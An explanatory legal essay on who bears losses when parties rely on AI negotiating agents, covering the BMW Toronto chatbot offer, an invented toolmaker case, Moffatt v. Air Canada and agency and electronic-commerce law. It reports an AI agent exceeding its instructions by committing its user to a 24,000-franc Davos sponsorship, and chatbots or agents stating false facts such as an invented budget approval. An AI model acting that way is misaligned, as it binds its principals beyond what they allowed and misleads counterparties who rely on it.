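# Who pays when someone relies on an AI agent's statements and the deal falls through

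## What is lost when a negotiation with an AI agent fails?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps. Companies and private people now use such agents to exchange messages with another party and negotiate a possible purchase, sale or job. The deployer is the person or company that uses the agent to negotiate on its behalf, and the counterparty is the other side, which may be a person, a company or another piece of software. A counterparty that believes what the agent writes may start work, buy materials or turn other customers away before anybody has signed anything. If the deal then falls through, somebody has to bear the cost. Precontractual liability is a duty to compensate for loss caused during negotiations, whether or not a contract follows. Judges and legislators developed most of its rules for human negotiators, long before AI agents existed.

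In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC News reported on a dispute between Zack Giacomelli and the car dealership BMW Toronto. Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 there in 2023, and when it needed major repairs he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" replied by text, asked some questions about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. A salesperson then called to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot, that the figure was a mistake and that the dealership would pay about C$20,000. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that Giacomelli didn't know he had been texting with software until that call. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted immediately.

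The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the software to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, he also said the dealership had programmed Quinn only to relay people's offers, not to negotiate on its own. From now on, only employees will present such offers.

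### Was there a contract in Toronto?

If the dealership had refused to honor the deal, a court would have had to decide whether the two sides already had a contract. The published accounts, which all trace back to CBC's report, differ on what the customer did. Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* says he accepted the C$27,162.79. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, says he asked for slightly more. Jalopnik reports a counteroffer of C$28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports C$28,000. Most of the accounts that follow the messages closely include a counteroffer, so he probably made one, but the amount is unsettled. Quinn replied that the sum sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

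In the common law, a counteroffer rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from Ontario's association of used-car dealers (UCDA), relies on that rule to conclude that no contract existed (OMVIC is the province's regulator of car sales). On this view, the first offer was no longer open when the salesperson called. But Quinn's answer to the counteroffer is ambiguous. A message that the team will consider a figure leaves the matter open, while an appointment to "lock in" sounds like acceptance. Edelstein writes that a lawyer CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. If it was, the price was presumably the higher one, and the dealership's eventual payment was between C$840 and C$1,340 less than that.

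The dealers' association also argued that Ontario law requires a signed written contract, that a chatbot is not registered as a salesperson, and that existing law makes no provision for a chatbot to bind a dealership. The last claim goes too far. Section 20 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* provides that an individual can form a contract with an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each response. The Act also lets electronic documents and signatures satisfy many requirements of writing, though whether a text from "Quinn" carries a signature would be a separate dispute. The Act's rule on mistakes lets an individual who makes a material error while dealing with an electronic agent escape the transaction under certain conditions, but it does not cover a deployer whose agent makes the error. The deployer would have to rely on the general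 law of mistake.

The dealership paid, so no court had to rule on any of this. If it hadn't, Giacomelli would have missed out on a gain of C$7,162.79, the difference between Quinn's figure and the dealership's. The accounts include no instance of him spending money because of the messages or turning away another buyer.

### Each side pays for its own attempt

Whether there is a contract matters because, without one, most legal systems start from the rule that each side bears its own negotiating costs. In the common-law version, as the American contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth explains in *Contracts* (1990), either side may walk away until one accepts the other's offer. Courts have little sympathy for someone who relies on an offer without accepting it, since that person could have accepted and been safe. They are even more reluctant to impose liability when nobody has made an offer yet.

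Farnsworth calls this the "aleatory view" of negotiations, from the Latin word for dice. A party enters talks hoping to gain from a deal, and risks its expenses and its other opportunities on the outcome. He quotes an English judge who said that a disappointed builder "undertakes this work as a gamble". The costs of failed bids are overheads, which the bidder is expected to earn back from successful bids. The rule reflects a worry that people will not open negotiations if they may have to pay for leaving them.

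The Principles of International Commercial Contracts have the same starting point. UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute in Rome, drew up these model rules for cross-border trade. Under Article 2.1.15, a party may negotiate as it likes and owes nothing merely because the talks end without a deal. The official comment gives competition as a reason, since a buyer that owed money to every supplier it turned down would talk to fewer suppliers. The wording is unchanged in the UNIDROIT (2016) edition. Legal systems differ over the exceptions. Klein and Bachechi observe that civil-law countries, whose private law rests on a code, have historically been more receptive to claims arising from failed talks, but they also see common-law courts becoming more willing to hear such claims.

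The comparison to a wager can also support exceptions. Someone who bets on a deal accepts the chance that the other side will find a better price, but it is much harder to argue that they accept the chance that the other side never meant to deal. The law can protect the freedom to negotiate without protecting people who negotiate with no intention of reaching a deal. UNIDROIT's comment gives the example of a company that hears a restaurant is for sale and opens lengthy talks, with no wish to buy, to keep the restaurant from a competitor. The company breaks off the talks once the competitor has bought elsewhere. The owner eventually sells for less than the competitor had offered, and the company owes the owner the difference.

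UNIDROIT's comment treats it as bad faith to mislead the other party about the nature or terms of the proposed contract, whether deliberately or "by negligence". Negligence matters more for AI agents. As far as the reports show, nobody at BMW Toronto meant to deceive anyone. An employee was unclear, the software mistook one number for another, and the message went out.

Scholars disagree about how far American courts go in imposing liability for failed negotiations. Farnsworth saw courts becoming more willing to impose it on any of four grounds: a benefit that one side unjustly keeps, a misrepresentation, a specific promise, or an agreement to negotiate in good faith. Schwartz and Scott, who looked at what courts do in practice, conclude that representations made in preliminary negotiations create no liability. They find that courts divide only once the parties have reached a preliminary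 agreement and one of them has invested in reliance on it. An AI agent's message could come before or after that point, depending on how much the parties had already settled.

### Three measures of loss

How much someone must pay is a separate question from whether they must pay at all. The standard terms for discussing the amount come from an article about broken contracts, but they also work for failed negotiations. In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, Fuller and Perdue (1936) distinguished three interests that a court might protect.

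In restitution, the court makes one side give up the value that the other handed over because of a promise. Reliance damages are meant to put the person who acted on the promise back where they were before it was made. Expectation damages are meant to put them where they would have been if the other side had performed.

Fuller and Perdue thought the moral claim was strongest for restitution, weaker for reliance and weakest for expectation. Following Aristotle, they reasoned that if A causes B to lose one unit and keeps it, the gap between them grows by two, but if nobody gains what B loses, it grows by only one. Expectation is the hardest to justify because it "compensates" people by giving them something they never had. That helps explain why UNIDROIT's comment lets the victim of bad-faith negotiations recover reliance losses but generally not the profit from the contract that was never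 made.

Reliance loss can include more than the money someone spent. Fuller and Perdue pointed out that people also forgo other opportunities because of a promise, but they left open whether damages should cover these, since it is hard to show that the promise caused the loss and that the loss was foreseeable. UNIDROIT's comment does include them. In another of its examples, a business negotiates at length for a loan with a bank's branch office, which discloses at the last minute that it had no authority to sign. The business can recover its expenses and the profits it would have made during the delay had it borrowed from another bank. An AI agent that negotiates without authority to conclude a deal is in a similar position to the branch office.

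In a builder's case from Open Casebook's *Remedies*, the expectation interest includes the money already spent as well as the lost profit. The builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work will cost $90,000. The owner repudiates the contract when the builder has spent $60,000, has been paid nothing and can salvage nothing. The builder's reliance interest is the $60,000. If the half-finished building is worth $40,000 to the owner, the restitution interest is $40,000. The expectation interest is $70,000, which is the price less the $30,000 the builder no longer has to spend. That amount is made up of the $10,000 profit and the $60,000 already spent, which the price would have covered.

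### The toolmaker

An invented case can help compare the rules. A pump maker's AI purchasing agent has been negotiating with a toolmaker over a set of production tools. The agent writes to the toolmaker, "The budget is approved and we will sign on Friday. Please start."

The toolmaker starts work and spends €80,000, including on a prototype worth €12,000, which it delivers and the pump maker keeps. Assume that the toolmaker can't resell or reuse the rest. It also turns down another job that would have earned it €25,000, to free its machines. The pump maker never signs the contract, which would have brought the toolmaker a profit of €200,000 after all its costs.

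In version A of the facts, the pump maker's management had never approved the budget, so the agent's first statement was false when it sent the message. In version B, management had approved the budget and later changed its mind.

| Measure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The prototype that the pump maker keeps | €12,000 |
| Reliance, expenses only | Everything the toolmaker spent | €80,000 |
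| Reliance with the lost job | Expenses plus the earnings it gave up | €105,000 |
| Expectation | The profit from the contract | €200,000 |

These amounts overlap, so the toolmaker cannot add them all up. The €80,000 in expenses includes the prototype, so if the pump maker pays for the prototype separately, €68,000 in expenses remains. The toolmaker also cannot add the lost job to the lost profit, because it would have had to turn that job down to earn the profit. To put the toolmaker where performance would have left it, a court would have to award €280,000, which is the profit plus the expenses the price would have covered. Legal systems differ widely in what they would actually award.

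### Who might pay, and on what ground

If no claim succeeds, the counterparty bears the loss. Here, the toolmaker is €80,000 poorer and has an idle machine. The obvious target for a claim is the deployer, the pump maker, provided that the law treats the agent's message as the pump maker's own (lawyers call this attribution). If the agent made up the budget approval, the pump maker may well want its money back from the developer, the company that built and supplied the AI model or agent product. An insurer may pay in place of any of them if somebody bought a policy that covers this kind of loss.

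In Toronto, the dealership that deployed the chatbot paid. The chatbot's signature included BMW's name, but BMW was not involved because the dealership is an independent business, as the Miami Herald notes.

The toolmaker has three main grounds for a claim, each based on part of the agent's short message. "The budget is approved" is a statement of fact. If it was false, the toolmaker can allege misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that leads someone to act to their loss. "We will sign on Friday" looks like a promise. Under the common-law doctrine of promissory estoppel, a promise can be binding without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. "Please start" invited the toolmaker to spend money before it had a contract. Civil-law courts may ask whether a party that does this and then withdraws has breached the duties of care and honesty that negotiators owe each other, under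 the doctrine of *culpa in contrahendo* ("fault in contracting").

In version A, the toolmaker can try claims based on the budget statement, the promise and the breaking-off of negotiations. In version B, the budget statement was true when the agent sent it, so only the other two claims remain. In both versions, the pump maker has the prototype in its workshop, so the toolmaker can ask for its value even if those claims fail.

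## Whose statement is it when an AI agent speaks?

The toolmaker can sue the pump maker only if a court treats the agent's message as the pump maker's own. This question of attribution is different from the question of authority, which is whether the pump maker had allowed the agent to send such a message. A message can count as a company's own even if nobody there approved it. BMW Toronto, for example, complained that the chatbot Quinn had no permission to negotiate, but the dealership didn't suggest that somebody else had sent the texts.

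*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, in which the two questions have different answers. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and accepted a corporate sponsorship that would cost 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

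Heyneman, who deployed the agent, had authorized it to seek access to Davos but had not told it to buy a sponsorship. If the organizers had turned away another sponsor because of the agent's promise and wanted to recover that loss from Heyneman, they would first have to show that the promise counted as his. Swiss law might well govern a deal about an event in Switzerland, so the American and United Nations rules below are applied to his case only to test the reasoning.

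### The agent as a tool

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it produces. American states took this approach in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for state legislatures. Like Ontario's statute, it has rules for the "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review. The official comment calls such a program a "tool" of the person who uses it, on the grounds that a tool has no will of its own.

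Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it "was the act of the person". According to the comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. In one example, a computer sends a purchase order when stock levels meet conditions its owner programmed, and the order is the owner's. The drafters conceded that this may look obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody would attribute a record to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it.

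Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, and so can an electronic agent and a human being. A deployer therefore can't escape the contract by arguing that no human on its side intended the deal. According to the comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine."

Section 9 is the more useful of the two when negotiations fail, since the toolmaker has no contract to enforce. UETA covers electronic records relating to a "transaction", which it defines as actions between two or more persons relating to business, commercial or governmental affairs. A message sent during bargaining seems to fit. But section 9 determines only whose record it is, and the record's effect depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and the rest of the law.

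The toolmaker would also have to prove that the message came from the pump maker's system. UETA's comment mentions access codes, cryptographic keys and even the line a fax machine prints across the top of a page as possible evidence. The pump maker could respond with evidence of forgery or hacking.

The reasoning about tools is harder to apply to an AI agent. The owner of the ordering computer chose the conditions for an order, so it makes sense to look for the owner's intention in the program, but nobody programmed Heyneman's agent to buy sponsorships. A court could still say that he accepted the risk when he let the agent negotiate without a spending limit, but it would then be allocating a risk more than discovering an intention. UETA's official comment acknowledges that the Act assumes software confined to its "preset programming", predicts programs that learn from experience and devise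 new instructions, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

Like Ontario's, UETA's rule on mistakes gives a deployer no special way out when its own agent errs. The comment calls that a "system error" and leaves it to any security procedure the parties agreed on, or else to the general law of mistake. Heyneman might struggle even to show such an error because, as far as anyone has reported, the software didn't malfunction. It pursued his goal in a way he hadn't considered.

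In the newsletter profhoffman, Hoffman notes that 49 states have adopted section 14. He reads the statutes as a complete rule of attribution that treats everything the agent did as done by the deployer. He makes this argument against Toomey, a scholar who sees a philosophical problem in contracts made by AI. Hoffman is right that the statutes don't require a court to examine the software's mental state, but his rule is broader than their text. According to the comment to section 9, that section "does not alter existing rules of law regarding attribution."

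The federal statute, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (the E-SIGN Act), most of which took effect in October 2000, is more cautious still. Under section 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped to form, create or deliver it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section doesn't define that phrase, so a court must find the rule of attribution elsewhere. E-SIGN also allows a state that enacts UETA to replace the federal provision with its own. For most American disputes, then, the answer will come from state law, meaning UETA and the older rules behind it.

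### The United Nations model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators, but it has no force until a country enacts it. The guide explains that the commission's earlier texts assumed that a party, or somebody acting for it, had programmed or operated the system. The new one is also meant for parties who use a system that another company runs and who have little control over its programming. Many deployers of AI agents are in that position.

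Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. If they have not agreed on one, an action "is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". The attribution stands even if the outcome was unexpected.

This fallback rule applies whether or not a contract follows. The guide treats negotiation as part of forming a contract and counts any statement, demand, notice or request as an action. "The budget is approved" would therefore be the pump maker's statement. Heyneman might object that he didn't use his agent "for that purpose", since he never wanted a sponsorship, but that objection would be hard to sustain under the guide. It directs courts to find the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and stood to benefit. That person need not have known about the individual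 steps. Nobody else has a stronger link to the promise than Heyneman, unless a court gave great weight to the developer's control over what the agent could do.

The guide describes attribution under Article 7 as ordinarily a preliminary step, so it does not by itself make Heyneman liable. A court then applies other rules to decide whether anybody owes anything. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges because legal systems have so many different requirements about states of mind.

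Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects a deployer surprised by its AI agent's action. The other side "is not entitled to rely on that action" if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce something unforeseen.

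Heyneman could make a fair case on the first condition. Someone who asks for a speaking slot or a few meetings doesn't usually expect to become a corporate sponsor, although paying is an obvious way to get into an expensive event. The second condition depends on what the businessman knew. If he thought he was writing to Heyneman or a human assistant, he had no particular reason for doubt. If he knew he was dealing with software that had begun by asking only for meetings, a court might expect him to check before treating a five-figure promise as settled. A deployer whose agent passes for a human may therefore find Article 8 harder to use.

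Article 8 refers to "a party to a contract", which is an odd limit when negotiations fail. According to the guide, the article presupposes a contract, though a party may also use it to deny that one exists. Heyneman could invoke it against a claim for the sponsorship fee. The toolmaker, however, doesn't say that it has a contract. It wants back what it spent before any contract existed, and the wording of Article 8 may give the pump maker no defense to that claim. Article 7's fallback rule refers to a "person", so it also applies where no contract follows. A country that enacted both articles could attribute an agent's surprising statements to the deployer in every failed negotiation but offer the matching protection only in disputes about contracts. The practical effect may be small, because Article 8 leaves other law in place and claims based on reliance commonly require the reliance to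 be reasonable.

Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle these points in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, as a follow-up to the Model Law. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Such terms help less when a toolmaker hears from a buyer's agent for the first time.

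### What the deployer allowed, and what it seemed to allow

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of a principal, under the principal's control and with the consent of both. UNCITRAL's guide leaves this law in place. If the pump maker had hired a purchasing consultant who ran the AI agent, Article 7 might attribute the AI agent's message to the consultant, and agency law would then determine whether the consultant's statement bound the pump maker.

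It is harder to say whether the same law can also govern the relationship between a deployer and its software. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* raises agency as one possible way to attribute the actions of an AI system that has become more than a tool. This would require one of two kinds of authority.

Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions to the agent, while apparent authority comes from what the principal shows outsiders and can exist even when the principal has privately forbidden the act. Suppose the pump maker gives its AI agent the title "purchasing manager" and honors ten orders that the agent places with a supplier. Before the eleventh order, management lowers the agent's spending limit without telling anyone outside the company, and the order exceeds the new limit. The supplier has a good argument that the order binds the pump maker, because the pump maker's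 own conduct made the authority look real. The agent's claims about its powers would not be enough, because otherwise anyone could create authority by asserting it.

Heyneman has the stronger argument on actual authority. Yao accepts that broad instructions can be ambiguous, but would not read a request for a speaking slot or some meetings as permission to spend a five-figure sum. A court might read "get me into Davos, whatever it takes" differently. Yao proposes using the agent's log as the main evidence of what goal the user set, whether a chain of intermediate steps connects that goal to the harmful act, whether the act fell within the permissions the user had granted, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation. In the Davos case, the sponsorship was still a means to the goal Heyneman had set. If an agent instead substitutes a new goal of its own,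 Yao would not hold the user responsible at all.

Apparent authority depends on facts that the published account doesn't establish. The businessman would have to point to something Heyneman did, beyond the agent's own assurances. Connecting the agent to his email account and letting it write in his name could be enough, much as giving an employee company letterhead and a senior title can be. A clear notice that the assistant could arrange meetings but not agree to payments would weigh against it. The test is awkward to apply when the counterparty has seen only messages that the software wrote, because the principal's conduct then consists almost entirely of switching the agent on and giving it access.

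A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, so he doesn't seem to have ratified the sponsorship. The €4,000 he paid to attend looks like a separate, smaller bargain. The organizers would have a stronger case if he had accepted a sponsor's benefits and then refused to pay for them.

Yao also favors users, but for a different reason that is less convincing for contracts. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, but someone who hires an independent contractor generally is not, because the contractor chooses the methods. Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the methods, so Yao compares the agent to a contractor and would look instead to the companies that failed to constrain it. Yao would reduce this protection for a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts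 or payments. But the contractor rule mainly concerns liability for injuries and other wrongs. A lawyer or broker is often an independent contractor too, and can still bind a client to a deal within the authority the client gave. An agent's control over its methods therefore doesn't settle whether its promise counts as the deployer's.

### The dispute over agency law

Some scholars welcome the comparison with human agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines the common law of agency with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what can go wrong when one party acts for another. Kolt considers both to be robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) find that the legal and technical ideas of an agent partly match. Lawyers and computer scientists both have to deal with incomplete instructions,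 and both have developed ways to keep an agent to what its principal wants. Heyneman's request was incomplete because it included no budget.

Desai (2026) uses agency law more sparingly, to identify what might go wrong, and turns to software engineering for remedies, whereas other scholars would impose rules made for humans on software. He argues that ordinary features of modern systems, such as the division between a client program that sends requests and a server that handles them, can control an AI agent in a different and arguably better way than the law disciplines a human one. A payment server that rejects any commitment above 500 francs would have protected Heyneman whether or not his agent was loyal.

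Lee counters in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law presumes a human agent. After analyzing how companies build and use AI agents, Lee concludes that today's agency law cannot deal with them adequately. Unlike software, a human agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and can lose money or a job for breaking those duties. An AI agent's behavior may also depend on rules set by a developer, a hosting company and a deployer, whose interests can differ.

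This objection is strongest against the agency rules that govern relations between principal and agent. It is weaker against apparent authority, which concerns the principal's conduct and what an outsider could reasonably believe. A supplier who has watched a company honor ten orders has the same reason to trust the eleventh, even if the software placing them has no legal duties. A court could therefore borrow the rules on apparent authority without treating the software as a person.

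The lack of a person does matter when there is no authority of either kind. In the common law, an outsider who relied on a human agent's false claim of authority can generally sue that agent for the loss. If software makes the same claim, the outsider has no human agent to sue. An outsider who cannot establish authority could end up worse off than if they had dealt with a dishonest employee, unless they have a claim against the company that supplied the software.

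Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* offers a way to treat a legal person, rather than the software, as the agent. The customer would be the principal, the company providing the AI service would be the legal agent, and the software would be that company's instrument. A court would look at what the provider's representations, disclaimers and industry standards communicated to outsiders about its authority. This approach suits a service that a company runs for its customers, but it fits poorly when a deployer installs, configures and operates the software itself. A provider may well also resist being the legal agent of millions of people whose negotiations it never sees.

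Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting* describes the orthodox view among European lawyers, which combines parts of the tool and agency approaches. On this view, the software has no legal personality and is only a technical means of expressing someone's will. Yet it binds the user only if it acts under an authority that the user has granted and that is enforceable against outsiders. That second requirement could free Heyneman from the sponsorship contract, but it would leave open whether he owed anything to someone who had relied on the agent's promise in good faith.

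### Outward words and inner minds

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that much of this dispute rests on a mistaken idea of intention. As the law firm Jones Walker summarizes the argument, the problem of autonomy dissolves "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically." Courts cannot observe intention directly, so they infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Contract law in particular holds people to the objective meaning of their words, which is what a reasonable recipient would take them to mean. For example, someone who signs an order for 100 pumps but privately wants ten is generally bound to buy 100.

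A court therefore need not decide whether an AI agent meant what it wrote. Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution through agency can serve the practical purposes for which other scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI, while keeping humans responsible and without claiming that software is conscious or has moral standing.

The argument is persuasive against the objection that a contract needs two minds, but less helpful in deciding who counts as the speaker. Courts use the objective approach to decide what a statement means once they have identified who made it. The promise in Davos was clear enough, but Heyneman would dispute that it was his. A reasonable recipient's understanding also depends on the circumstances, which may include knowing that the writer is software with limited instructions.

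Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* defines the remaining problem more narrowly, as deciding when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later actions together amount to assent. On that definition, Heyneman's instruction matters as much as the agent's message. The toolmaker's position is easier in one respect, because it needs to show only that the pump maker is answerable for a statement or promise the toolmaker relied on, not that the pump maker assented to a contract. A buyer that appoints an agent to discuss budgets and dates will find it hard to deny responsibility for the agent's messages about them.

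### California's bar on blaming the AI

Defendants have sometimes tried to use the software's independence in their defense. Gilbert + Tobin note that the defendants in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and *Quoine v. B2C2* both argued that a system was more than a tool, though for opposite purposes. A California statute now bars one version of this argument. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), such a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

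The rule was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defense. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would use it to exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence that might show the defendant didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shared the fault with somebody else. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available. The final text preserves every other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence about the comparative fault of others.

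AB 316 thus removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Yao adds that the law doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the design of the system. It also contains no rule on authority. In California, Heyneman could not defend himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but he could presumably still argue that he never gave it power to buy a sponsorship and never made it look as if he had. The two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, so a court will have to decide how to distinguish them.

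It is also unclear how far the law applies to contract disputes. Its wording concerns AI that "caused a harm", which fits a toolmaker that wasted €80,000 relying on a false message better than a seller who wants the agreed price. If the toolmaker sued in California on version A of the facts, the pump maker could not defend itself by saying that its agent had made up the budget approval by itself. The toolmaker would still have to show that the law gives a remedy for a false statement that no human at the pump maker knew about.

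## When must someone pay for an AI agent's false statement?

To win a claim for misrepresentation, the toolmaker must usually prove five things: the pump maker made a statement of fact, the statement was false, the pump maker was at fault, the toolmaker relied on the statement, and the toolmaker lost money as a result. In version A, where management had never approved the budget, fault is the hardest to prove because no human at the pump maker wrote the message or knew the agent had sent it.

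### Fact, opinion and prediction

"The budget is approved" is a statement of fact because the pump maker either had approved the budget or hadn't. "This is a very promising project" would be an opinion, and courts seldom give a remedy for an opinion unless the speaker didn't hold it or implied that known facts supported it. Quinn's C$27,162.79 in Toronto was an offer, so it was neither true nor false, even though it resulted from a mistake.

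"We will sign on Friday" is about the future, but it implies that the pump maker already intends to sign. The common law treats a present intention as a fact, and an English judge said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. When software writes the sentence, the relevant intention is presumably the deployer's. If the pump maker's managers hadn't decided whether to buy the tools, the agent misstated their intention as well as their budget.

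A true statement can also become false before the other side has finished acting on it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his medical practice gave an accurate figure for its income, then fell ill and lost most of his patients before the sale. The English Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyer. Version B, in which management approved the budget and later changed its mind, could therefore also lead to a misrepresentation claim if the toolmaker was still spending money and nobody told it about the change. A human purchasing manager would probably hear about the decision and call the toolmaker. An AI agent can correct its earlier message only if somebody has given it access to the new information.

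### Fraud, negligence and liability without fault

Fraud, which common-law courts also call deceit, requires dishonesty. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English courts have required proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. Carelessness is not enough. A claimant who proves fraud doesn't need to show that the speaker owed them a duty of care, and an English court will not reduce the damages because the claimant was careless.

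Negligence is easier to prove, but the claimant must first establish a duty of care. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a customer of the bank could pay for some advertising. The bank gave a favorable reference "without responsibility", the customer's business failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that a person who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it, even if they have no contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

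The toolmaker has a weaker claim than someone who asks a bank for a reference, because courts generally expect parties negotiating a commercial deal to look after their own interests. Its best argument probably rests on the last part of the agent's message. The pump maker knew something the toolmaker didn't, told the toolmaker about it, and in the same message asked it to start spending. That looks more like an assumption of responsibility than ordinary sales talk does.

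In the United States, courts often start from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. It covers people who supply false information to guide others in their business, if they do so in the course of their own business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable if they obtained or communicated the information without reasonable care and the other side justifiably relied on it. The pump maker fits this wording well, but states apply the rule differently. New York requires a special relationship between the parties, and some other states largely limit the claim to defendants whose business is supplying information.

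Section 2(1) of England's Misrepresentation Act 1967 would suit the toolmaker much better, but it doesn't apply. It requires the defendant to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made, so the claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. This would greatly help a claimant suing over an AI agent's statement, since the deployer has the logs and knows how it tested the software. But the section protects only a person who has entered into a contract with the party that made the misrepresentation. The pump maker would have had to justify its agent's statement if it had signed on Friday, but it never signed, so the toolmaker has to prove carelessness. The toolmaker's contract with a steel supplier, made in reliance on the message, doesn't help either, because the supplier didn't make the statement.

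In Australia, a company may have to pay for a misleading statement even if it was honest and careful and had no contract with whoever relied on it. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and anyone who loses money because of such conduct can claim damages. Despite the law's name, businesses can use it against each other. A separate rule covers statements about the future, which could include "We will sign on Friday." Such a statement counts as misleading if the speaker lacked reasonable grounds for it, and the speaker has to put forward evidence of those grounds. The court does not have to consider what anyone at the pump maker knew, but it may reduce the damages if the toolmaker failed to take reasonable care of its own interests.

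### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within days. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

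Air Canada said it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

Rivers found that Air Canada, as a service provider dealing with a consumer, owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading. He gave only brief reasons for finding that it hadn't. The airline argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but it didn't explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. Rivers didn't discuss how Air Canada had built, tested or monitored the chatbot,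 because the airline had given him no information about it. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the error and the airline's failure to explain it. A deployer that could show it had tested its chatbot well might persuade a judge that the same error wasn't negligent.

The award is also a little odd, because it gave Moffatt what they would have saved if the chatbot's statement had been true, though Rivers aimed to put them in the position they would have been in if the chatbot had never made it. He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, so the loss would be the price of the tickets less whatever the flights were worth to Moffatt. Rivers instead treated the bereavement fare, about C$380 each way before taxes and charges, as the market value of the flights. He awarded the difference between that and the price paid, which was C$650.88 (C$812.02 with interest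 and fees). The toolmaker shouldn't expect as much, because the usual measure for misrepresentation would cover its expenses and perhaps the job it turned down, but not the profit on a contract it never had.

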